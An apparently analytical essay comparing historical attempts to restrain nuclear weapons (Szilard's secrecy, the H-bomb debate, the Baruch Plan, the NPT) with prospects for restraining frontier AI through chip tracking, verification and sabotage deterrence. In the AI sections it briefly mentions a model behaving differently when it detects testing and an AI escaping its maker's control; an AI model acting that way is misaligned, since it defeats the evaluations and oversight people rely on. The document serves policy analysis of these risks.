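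Some employees decided that their companies would not hold back enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported the resignation and the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science. Hubinger judged the current models low-risk but personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Like Amodei, Hubinger fears the technology but has kept working on it.

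David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, urged others to follow in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

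Such departures deprive a company of skills and damage its reputation, and Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that companies care about both. They also leave fewer people inside who will look for faults and object when they find them. The employees who tested GPT-6.1 Astra could help stop its release because they were still at OpenAI. But OpenAI's executives also brushed aside warnings from inside the company, so whether a worried employee does more good by staying depends on whether executives listen.

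## How attempts to leave nuclear weapons unbuilt turned out

The physicists who first understood how to make a nuclear weapon tried many of the same things as today's worried AI researchers. They withheld results, petitioned their government and advised it not to build, and one of them resigned. A bomb, unlike an AI model, is dangerous by design, but we can use these efforts to test the same three premises because we know how they turned out.

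### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and a large enough mass of the right element would explode. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had just dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

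Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction until January 1939, when he heard in New York that chemists in Germany had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, who was studying fission at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

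By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to withhold the results. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision. Ord points out that Fermi could have published alone, and that he avoided the unilateralist's curse by going along with the majority.

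The group had no control over a laboratory in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie and two colleagues had just published the same finding. Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split atom releases, which was the crucial number. On March 31 Szilard's allies telegraphed a proposal to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised to support the plan, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

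Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results. Weart reconstructs his team's reasons from letters and interviews. They believed in open science and thought that a bomb was many years away. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They expected the manuscripts to leak to Germany anyway, and a mistaken American news release had convinced them that a rival had already announced the main result. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. On April 22 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and within a week German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

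The coverage premise failed here. Nearly every laboratory that mattered had agreed to withhold its results, but Joliot-Curie's refusal undid the agreement. He had considered the danger but thought it was more distant than Szilard did, and he doubted that others would keep quiet if he did.

Szilard had more success in 1940 at persuading physicists to keep their results secret. Fermi and a student had found that very pure graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. When Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, gave up on it, and relied instead on heavy water, which they never obtained enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper describing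 how to make the element now called plutonium, which was the easiest route to a bomb. By the summer a committee of physicists was screening American papers on fission before publication, without government help.

Weart thinks that publishing the graphite measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently did not notice. Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with AI risk, to check the popular story that Szilard foresaw the danger and successfully reduced it (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she found that he had limited or ambiguous success, though he probably helped bring about the later censorship and made physicists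 more aware of where their work could lead.

Szilard also never meant his secrecy to stop every country from building the bomb. In August 1939 he arranged for Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and the letter led to the first American programme.

### Racing a German bomb that did not exist

Fear of Germany drew many scientists into the work. Otto Frisch helped start the British programme with a memorandum in 1940. He later said he had pursued the idea of a bomb, rather than dropping it and telling nobody, because Britain was at war, the idea was reasonably obvious, and some German scientists had probably had it too.

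The fear of a German bomb was well founded at the time. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and in April 1942 German physicists achieved a net gain of neutrons in an experimental reactor, three months before the Americans. But they didn't press for a much larger programme, and the German work lost its priority that year and more or less stopped. The Americans were still racing Germany when the Manhattan Project, their effort to build the bomb, began in earnest in September 1942. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and, with the earlier research, cost about $1.8 billion.

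Ord is surprised by how little Britain and the United States did to learn about the German programme. He suspects that some of their scientists would have stopped work if they had known that Germany had cut its programme back. In 1943, because they knew so little, some of them feared that Germany might have a weapon that would poison food supplies with radioactive material. They began planning one themselves, but dropped the idea after further analysis. Better information could also have made matters worse, because German leaders would very likely have expanded their own programme if they had known in 1942 how seriously the Americans were taking the bomb.

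By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the Allied bomb, had joined only so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using one. He had already been shaken to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he was gone by the end of the year. He seems to have been the only scientist who quit for that reason. In a 1985 memoir, he recalled that the colleagues who stayed most often cited curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to end the war with Japan quickly or feared for their careers.

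Germany surrendered in May 1945, and ten weeks later the project tested the first atomic bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico. By then its leaders had other reasons to finish. The bomb might save lives by making an invasion of Japan unnecessary, and it might strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him.

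Most of those who stayed did not think it was wrong to build the bomb, but the project continued after the original reason for it was gone. Frisch and Einstein had accepted the danger of the bomb because they thought a German bomb would be more dangerous. When that threat disappeared, the project had a large staff and a nearly finished product, and people found new reasons to complete it. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

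### Calculating whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to ignite the surrounding air and spread the fire around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

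The scientists did the calculations at once and concluded that it could not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after Trinity. Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse and loses it when its electrons give off radiation. The fire can spread only if the gain is greater than the loss, so the authors compared the two by means of a safety factor:

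safety factor = energy lost / energy gained.

As long as this factor is above 1, the air cools and the fire goes out. Where they lacked measurements, the authors assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided. Even so, the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, though it fell to about 1.6 at the highest temperatures. According to a passage from the abstract reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs much larger than any then planned could heat the air that much, and even then a further cooling process would stop the reaction.

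The report ended less confidently. The argument was complex and had little experimental support, so the authors called for more work. Physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory settled the matter in 1979. They found that no bomb could set off such a reaction in the air or the sea as they are. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite them. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.)

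This episode strongly supports the recognition premise. The builders imagined a catastrophe nobody had ever seen, took it seriously in wartime and checked the risk before the first test. Compton's reaction also supports the motive premise, at least for a disaster that would kill the builders too. Ord is glad that they checked but criticises how they did it. Secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations, and everyone involved had reasons to hope that the bomb was safe. He suggests that a second team should have worked on the problem independently, and that another group should have been assigned to argue against going ahead.

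Other builders were less careful. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might spread without limit, and got no final answer. Speer recalled that Hitler sometimes joked that the scientists might set the globe on fire.

### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers overlooked

Eight years after the report on the atmosphere, American scientists made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. On March 1, 1954, they tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic bomb heats and compresses a second fuel until its nuclei fuse. Bravo's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing, but the very fast neutrons in the explosion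 split it, which made more tritium and released more neutrons.

The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 or so. Ord gives the forecast as 5 megatons, Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* reproduces a press report of 4 to 6, and minutes of the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the government on nuclear weapons, give a range of 2 to 8. The yield was far above even the widest of these ranges. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

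Ord argues that the Bravo error makes it hard to be confident that the chance of a major error in the earlier calculation about the atmosphere was below 1%, which he considers the least anyone should demand when humanity is at stake. Bravo's designers got their calculation wrong even though they had spent longer on it and knew more about fusion than the scientists of 1942.

The Bravo calculation was more fragile than the one for the atmosphere. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the bomb's yield, while the 1946 report on the atmosphere deliberately overestimated the danger and still found a margin of safety. Overestimating the danger protects against wrong values for the reactions considered, but not against leaving a reaction out, which was the mistake with Bravo. The 1946 report acknowledged this limit by mentioning a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere might burn in some less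 simple way.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

After Hiroshima, some powerful officials thought that only international control could prevent an arms race. Bohr had proposed in 1944 that the Allies tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea. In March 1946 a US government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its most influential adviser, published a more detailed plan. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Inspectors could not easily tell whether a country was enriching uranium for power or for bombs, but if only the authority was allowed to enrich it, any country caught doing so would be breaking the rules. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan relied on openness and US-Soviet cooperation rather than on immediate punishment.

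Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14. He opened by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch had added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

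The order of these steps was a large part of the problem, because each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own programme while the Americans still had a monopoly, and then trust them to disarm. Soviet diplomats proposed that countries first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then agree on controls. The Americans would then have had to give up their advantage before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. About two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began a new series of atomic tests at Bikini. The essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts that the talks dragged on until the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952.

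Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied efforts from 1944 to 1951 to put nuclear weapons under international control. They found that radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical", because a government can earn goodwill by backing a plan it expects its rival to reject. They attribute the failure of these efforts partly to growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, fears for national sovereignty, American domestic politics and excessive secrecy. The secrecy made it harder for officials to deliberate well and for governments to trust one another.

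No version of the plan may have been workable. In August 1945, Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies had already delivered detailed designs from Los Alamos. Ord reports that spying is often thought to have saved the Soviets one to two years. American leaders did not know how close Stalin was to a bomb, and if they expected their monopoly to last, they had little reason to give up much for an agreement.

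### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test ended that monopoly and started an argument in Washington about how to respond. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Nobody yet knew how to make one. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

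The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, reported on October 30 that none of the eight members present supported a high-priority programme to develop the Super, or hydrogen bomb, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. They were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general, and the same report recommends making more bomb material and developing atomic weapons for use on the battlefield.

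The committee objected to the weapon itself. An atomic bomb can only be made so powerful, but if designers could get fusion fuel to burn, they could make the explosion larger by using more of it, and the fuel was cheap. The members expected a weapon that would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and devastate hundreds of square miles. They thought it would be useful mainly for killing civilians in vast numbers, and they knew of no peaceful application. They also noted that nobody could find out whether a design worked without building and exploding it. The usual compromise of doing the research and deciding later whether to build was therefore not really available.

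The members disagreed about what kind of promise the United States should make.

| | Majority (Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others) | Minority (Fermi and Isidor Rabi) |
|---|---|---|
| What the US should do | Promise without conditions not to develop the Super | Declare it wrong to develop the Super, and invite other countries to join a pledge against it |
| Main reason | The danger to humanity far outweighs any military advantage | The weapon is "an evil thing considered in any light" |
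| What if the Soviets build one? | American work would not deter them, and existing atomic bombs could answer an attack | Other countries could probably detect a test, and existing atomic bombs could answer it |

The majority also hoped that an American refusal would set an example and limit "the totality of war". Fermi, who had called Szilard's plea for secrecy "nuts" ten years earlier, wanted the president to tell the world that the weapon was ethically wrong.

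The commissioners voted three to two against a crash programme. Strauss, Teller, the military chiefs and influential members of Congress pressed for one. The public took no part because the dispute involved very few people and was secret until near the end, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. On January 31, 1950, Truman met the three officials he had asked for advice. He asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon. They said yes, and the meeting was over within minutes. That day Truman announced that he had directed the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

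The people best able to judge the weapon accurately described its dangers to the government in writing before anyone knew how to build it, so failure to recognize the danger was not the problem. They held back, as the motive premise predicts, but Truman had the final say, and the deciding factor for him was that a rival might not hold back.

The advisers' own restraint also weakened once the bomb no longer looked clumsy and uncertain. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would clearly work. At a 1954 government hearing on whether he was a security risk, Oppenheimer said the new programme was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue against it. He also denied, in testimony printed in Time's *National Affairs*, that the committee's opposition had ever been unqualified and permanent, although the majority had written that the Super should never be produced.

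### Whether the Soviets would have held back too

The United States exploded its first true hydrogen device on November 1, 1952, with a force of about 10 megatons. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Historians still disagree about whether American restraint could have prevented the Soviet tests.

The strongest testimony that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb comes from Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the project, already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have persuaded them to give it up. He believed they would have seen an American refusal to build it as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued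 either way. Early Soviet interest in the weapon supports his account. In October 1945, more than four years before Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, Beria sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr about a superbomb, among other things.

Sakharov had no motive to flatter Stalin or excuse the Americans. But he was a young physicist at the time, not one of Stalin's advisers, and he was judging how Stalin and those advisers would have responded to an offer that nobody made. The essay in The New York Review of Books points out that neither government asked the other whether there was an alternative, and suggests that both may have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

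Rabi had wanted to seek something like a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, and to build one only if that failed. According to a later article in The New York Review of Books, both the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb and the officials who wanted it ignored his suggestion. Such a ban would have required little trust, because if nobody could develop the weapon without testing it, and other countries could detect a test, each side would soon have known if the other had cheated. A State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer made a last attempt in 1952, urging the government not to carry out the first test. The government went ahead with the test four months before Stalin died.

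Even if Sakharov was right, declining to build the hydrogen bomb might not have harmed the United States much. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, argued this in 1975 in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The United States would still have had a 500-kiloton fission bomb, more than thirty times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, which it exploded two weeks after the first hydrogen test. York thought the Soviets would probably have taken longer to develop a true hydrogen bomb without an American test to show them a better way. He concluded that following Oppenheimer's advice would almost surely not have led to the disaster people had expected.

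Truman and his advisers had assumed that if the Soviets could build the hydrogen bomb, the United States had to build it first. The committee had argued that this did not follow, because a large stock of atomic bombs would deter an attack with hydrogen bombs too.

Later Soviet leaders sometimes responded to restraint, but not reliably. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing without a treaty. The Soviets resumed in September 1961 and the next month set off the largest explosion ever made. On June 10, 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. By then all three had hydrogen bombs, and the treaty still allowed them to test underground.

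### How few countries built the bomb

In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that, unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975.

| Year | Number Kennedy feared | Countries that had built and still had a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | | 4 (United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France) |
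| 1970 | 10 | 6 (adding China and, by most accounts, Israel) |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 (adding India, which had tested a device) |
| 2026 | | 9 (adding Pakistan and North Korea) |

Kennedy was describing what would happen if nobody acted, and governments did act, so the table doesn't show that he was wrong. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear material, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

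The Baruch Plan and the treaty both asked countries to give up a weapon that others already had, but the treaty did better. Hatz reports an explanation by Boudreaux, another scholar of nuclear history. In 1946, Soviet leaders saw the American offer as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. By the late 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other, and both stood to lose if more countries got the bomb. The treaty also asked less of the superpowers, since they could keep their own weapons.

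Many of the countries that held back could have built a bomb. Sweden pursued the option for years and then dropped it. South Korea and Taiwan had secret programmes that they gave up under American pressure. Several others relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the warheads on their territory to Russia. Fear of nuclear war probably influenced all these decisions, but so did inspections, alliances, threats and the great difficulty of making the material for a bomb. Enriching uranium accounted for most of the cost of the Manhattan Project.

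South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had made six bombs by 1989, when F. W. de Klerk became president and ordered the programme closed. Workers dismantled the bombs, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk did not tell the public until 1993, after which international inspectors confirmed his account. He said the threat to South Africa had receded because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, and the bombs had begun to hinder better relations with other countries. Critics suspect that his government also wanted to keep the bombs from a future black-majority government.

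South Africa's case only partly supports the motive premise. It shows that a government can give up a dangerous technology even after paying for it and making it work. But de Klerk gave up the bombs when they were no longer useful, not because he had discovered they were dangerous.

The countries that kept their weapons also built far more than the scientists of 1949 had thought necessary. The world total peaked at about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. The United States and Russia dismantled most of theirs after the Cold War, but Glaser told an audience of physicists in March 2025 that the world total was rising again for the first time since the Cold War (*How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, 2025).

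## Where the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds and fails

Declining to build a dangerous technology requires recognizing the danger first, which is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. Everyone who has built an atomic bomb knew they were building one. The Castle Bravo explosion was larger than its designers expected, but they had set out to make an enormous one. A company can build a dangerous AI while trying to make a useful product, and may sell it for months before anyone notices the danger.

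### Measuring the danger

The physicists of 1942 could check on paper whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because they knew a good deal about the reactions involved. Developers have no comparable theory of how a neural network will behave, and AI inspectors would have the same difficulty. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No detector can show whether a model is misaligned. Interpretability research might eventually provide one, but Fujimoto and Benz doubt that its methods can yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

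AI developers have the advantage of being able to test a model thousands of times before releasing it, whereas the advisers of 1949 knew that only a full explosion would show whether a hydrogen bomb worked. Frequent testing can make up for weak theory when the tests reveal faults. It helps much less if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Hiroshima also showed every government what a nuclear weapon does, but Hatz reports that several scholars see no similar consensus about the risks of AI. A serious incident might create one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, imagine a terrorist attack that uses AI, a near miss, or an experiment that clearly shows a severe threat. They note that the September 11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis both led fairly quickly to international cooperation, even between rivals. But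 governments would then recognise the danger only after something had gone badly wrong, or nearly had.

### What a builder gains and what it risks

Governments built nuclear weapons for security, and a government that gave them up lost no income. Private companies build most frontier AI, and they can sell each model they develop on the way to a dangerous one. A company that stops developing these models loses revenue immediately, and its investors may lose a large amount of money. In this respect, the motive premise is harder to satisfy for AI than for nuclear weapons.

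In another respect, declining to build dangerous AI should be easier than declining to build nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon normally harms its owner's enemies, and only when the owner chooses. Truman could believe that the hydrogen bomb would make the world more dangerous and still think that the United States would be safer with it than without it. An AI that nobody can control threatens its maker as much as anyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even the maker's allies would have reason to be alarmed. A government that was certain its AI would escape control would have no reason to build it, just as Compton would have had no reason to build an atomic bomb that he knew would ignite the atmosphere. The government would also have less reason to fear that a rival would build such an AI, provided the rival was equally certain.

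This is the best case for expecting more restraint over AI than over nuclear weapons, but few governments are close to certain. If a government thinks a system will probably obey it and bring lasting dominance, the system looks much more like the hydrogen bomb. President Trump has said that "Whoever wins AI wins", as Kluth reports in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

Kluth compares the AI race to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A crash is the worst outcome for both, so a driver who is sure the other won't swerve should swerve. But unilaterally stopping work on AI protects a country much less than swerving protects a driver, because a rival's AI accident could still destroy the country.

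Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that some arms control agreements between nuclear rivals depended partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to accept limits, or even to let its rival see how far ahead it was. Both countries might gain from an agreement if they expected any lead to be temporary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives some reason to expect this, because a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, which might be slow or unworkable.

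### Counting chips as inspectors count uranium

The coverage premise held up fairly well for nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI. They are physical objects, companies need very large numbers of them to train a frontier model, and only a few firms can manufacture them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips themselves, not just looking for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites, none of which would look important alone. Export controls make tracking easier because they leave fewer countries with large numbers of chips.

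Chips are harder to control than uranium in several ways. They give off no detectable radiation. In 1946 hardly anyone outside the United States had enriched uranium, but data centres around the world are already full of AI chips, most of which do harmless work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes two ways to prevent large-scale training. Governments could ensure that the necessary chips do not exist, or they could let people keep their chips and verify how they use them. It proposes the second so that people could keep using existing services such as ChatGPT.

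A finished model is also harder to contain than a finished bomb. Someone who steals a model, or downloads an open-weight one, can copy it without limit, which a thief can't do with a warhead. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts the rare materials and complex plants that a bomb requires with the low cost of distributing a model once its parameters are public. Controls on chips could at best limit how many copies people run.

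Software progress may be the most serious difference. Bomb designers learned to use less material, but physics sets a minimum. For AI, Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, if training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips several months today, the same job would take about 2,800 chips in two years and 460 in three. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so within three years a dangerous project could be too small for them to catch. If the true rate were only twofold, the project would still need 12,500 chips after three years. Tracking chips could therefore delay dangerous AI, but nobody knows for how long.

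### What inspectors could check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors worldwide. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), countries did not settle on a model inspection agreement until thirteen years after the agency's founding. The Soviet Union objected to foreign inspectors for much of the Cold War, so the first treaties to limit the superpowers' weapons relied on satellites, seismographs and spying.

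Even a small remaining doubt about compliance could prevent an agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and an inspector who came to check might also spy. Daley points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical calculation. This was not the only disagreement, but the treaty the two countries signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

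Inspectors of AI could do some of the same work now, but not all of it.

| What an inspector needs to know | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the declared material? | Cameras, sensors and visits keep track of it | Inspectors could count the chips in data centres and install cameras now |
| Has anyone hidden more? | Satellites and spies look for secret plants | Spies, whistleblowers and records of chip sales might reveal it |
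| What does the owner use it for? | Instruments measure radiation and enrichment | Most of the tools for checking this without exposing secrets still need years of work |
| Is the finished system dangerous? | A detector can identify a type of warhead | No measurement settles the question |

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking how a country uses its chips. Three rely on people: programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start these with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. The other three rely on security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A country could probably get round these until engineers make substantial progress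 on them.

Scher and Thiergart consider some simpler measures promising. Inspectors could restrict how fast data flows in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still be used to answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but could not be combined efficiently with thousands of other chips to train a large model. This would require physical access to the data centre and only small changes to existing technology. They conclude that physical access, if governments are willing to grant it, can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

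Governments may be unwilling to accept inspections because inspectors could learn too much. A rival could use a company's stolen code and training methods to catch up. Daley argues that AI tools would help inspectors find violations in a data centre's records, but would also help them work out secrets from those records. The inspected country would then want to hand over less. That would leave inspectors with more doubt, which opponents of the agreement could use to demand still more access.

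Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs and let monitors watch them. This would give each country warning of what the other was doing, without making either stop.

Verification also does not show that dangerous AI can be recognized. Inspectors who count warheads are counting the dangerous objects themselves, but confirming that a company used less computing power than a treaty allows does not directly show whether its model is safe. Baker and colleagues accept that someone would still have to work out which technical rules reduce the risk.

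Ferguson (2026), a historian, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, although their leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May and asked officials to set up a channel for further talks. Nuclear arms control was itself in decline. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, had expired in February.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

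Countries that can't agree on inspections might still stop one another by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate or destroy it, and that the rival, knowing this, would hesitate to begin. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate.

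Under MAIM, each country watches the other's AI projects and says what it would not tolerate. The main example is a large fleet of AI systems that develops the next generation of AI without human researchers. If a rival started such a project, the country would first interfere with it secretly, for example by corrupting a model's training. If the rival carried on, the country would escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on other targets. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this only has to work for some years, until countries can replace it with inspections.

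Under MAIM, fear of attack gives a builder who sees the danger but wants to go ahead anyway a new motive to stop. But someone still has to recognise the danger, and that job falls to a foreign intelligence service, which usually knows less about a model than the people who built it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations who said the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them in January 2025. Its developers attributed their success partly to better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

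Mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that a rival has started a forbidden project. Suppose that spies would detect such a project 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About 70% of alarms would be false, so a country that acted on every alarm would usually attack a harmless project. If it waited for more evidence, it might miss a forbidden one.

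Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. They also cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to react. A country could begin with mild sabotage and see how its rival responded.

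MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the sabotage probably would not do enough. Developers who noticed that someone had corrupted a training run could go back to an earlier copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese players often sabotage each other's projects, but the essay's author had never seen this halt AI development.

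Delay deters a government less when the prize is very large. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds, and the government cares only about the average result. If the only threat is sabotage of the project, the government will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of failure is above 90%. If it also expects to lose 50 from attacks on other targets, any chance of failure above 40% is enough to stop it. Threatening wider attacks is therefore a much stronger deterrent, but those attacks are also the most likely to start a war.

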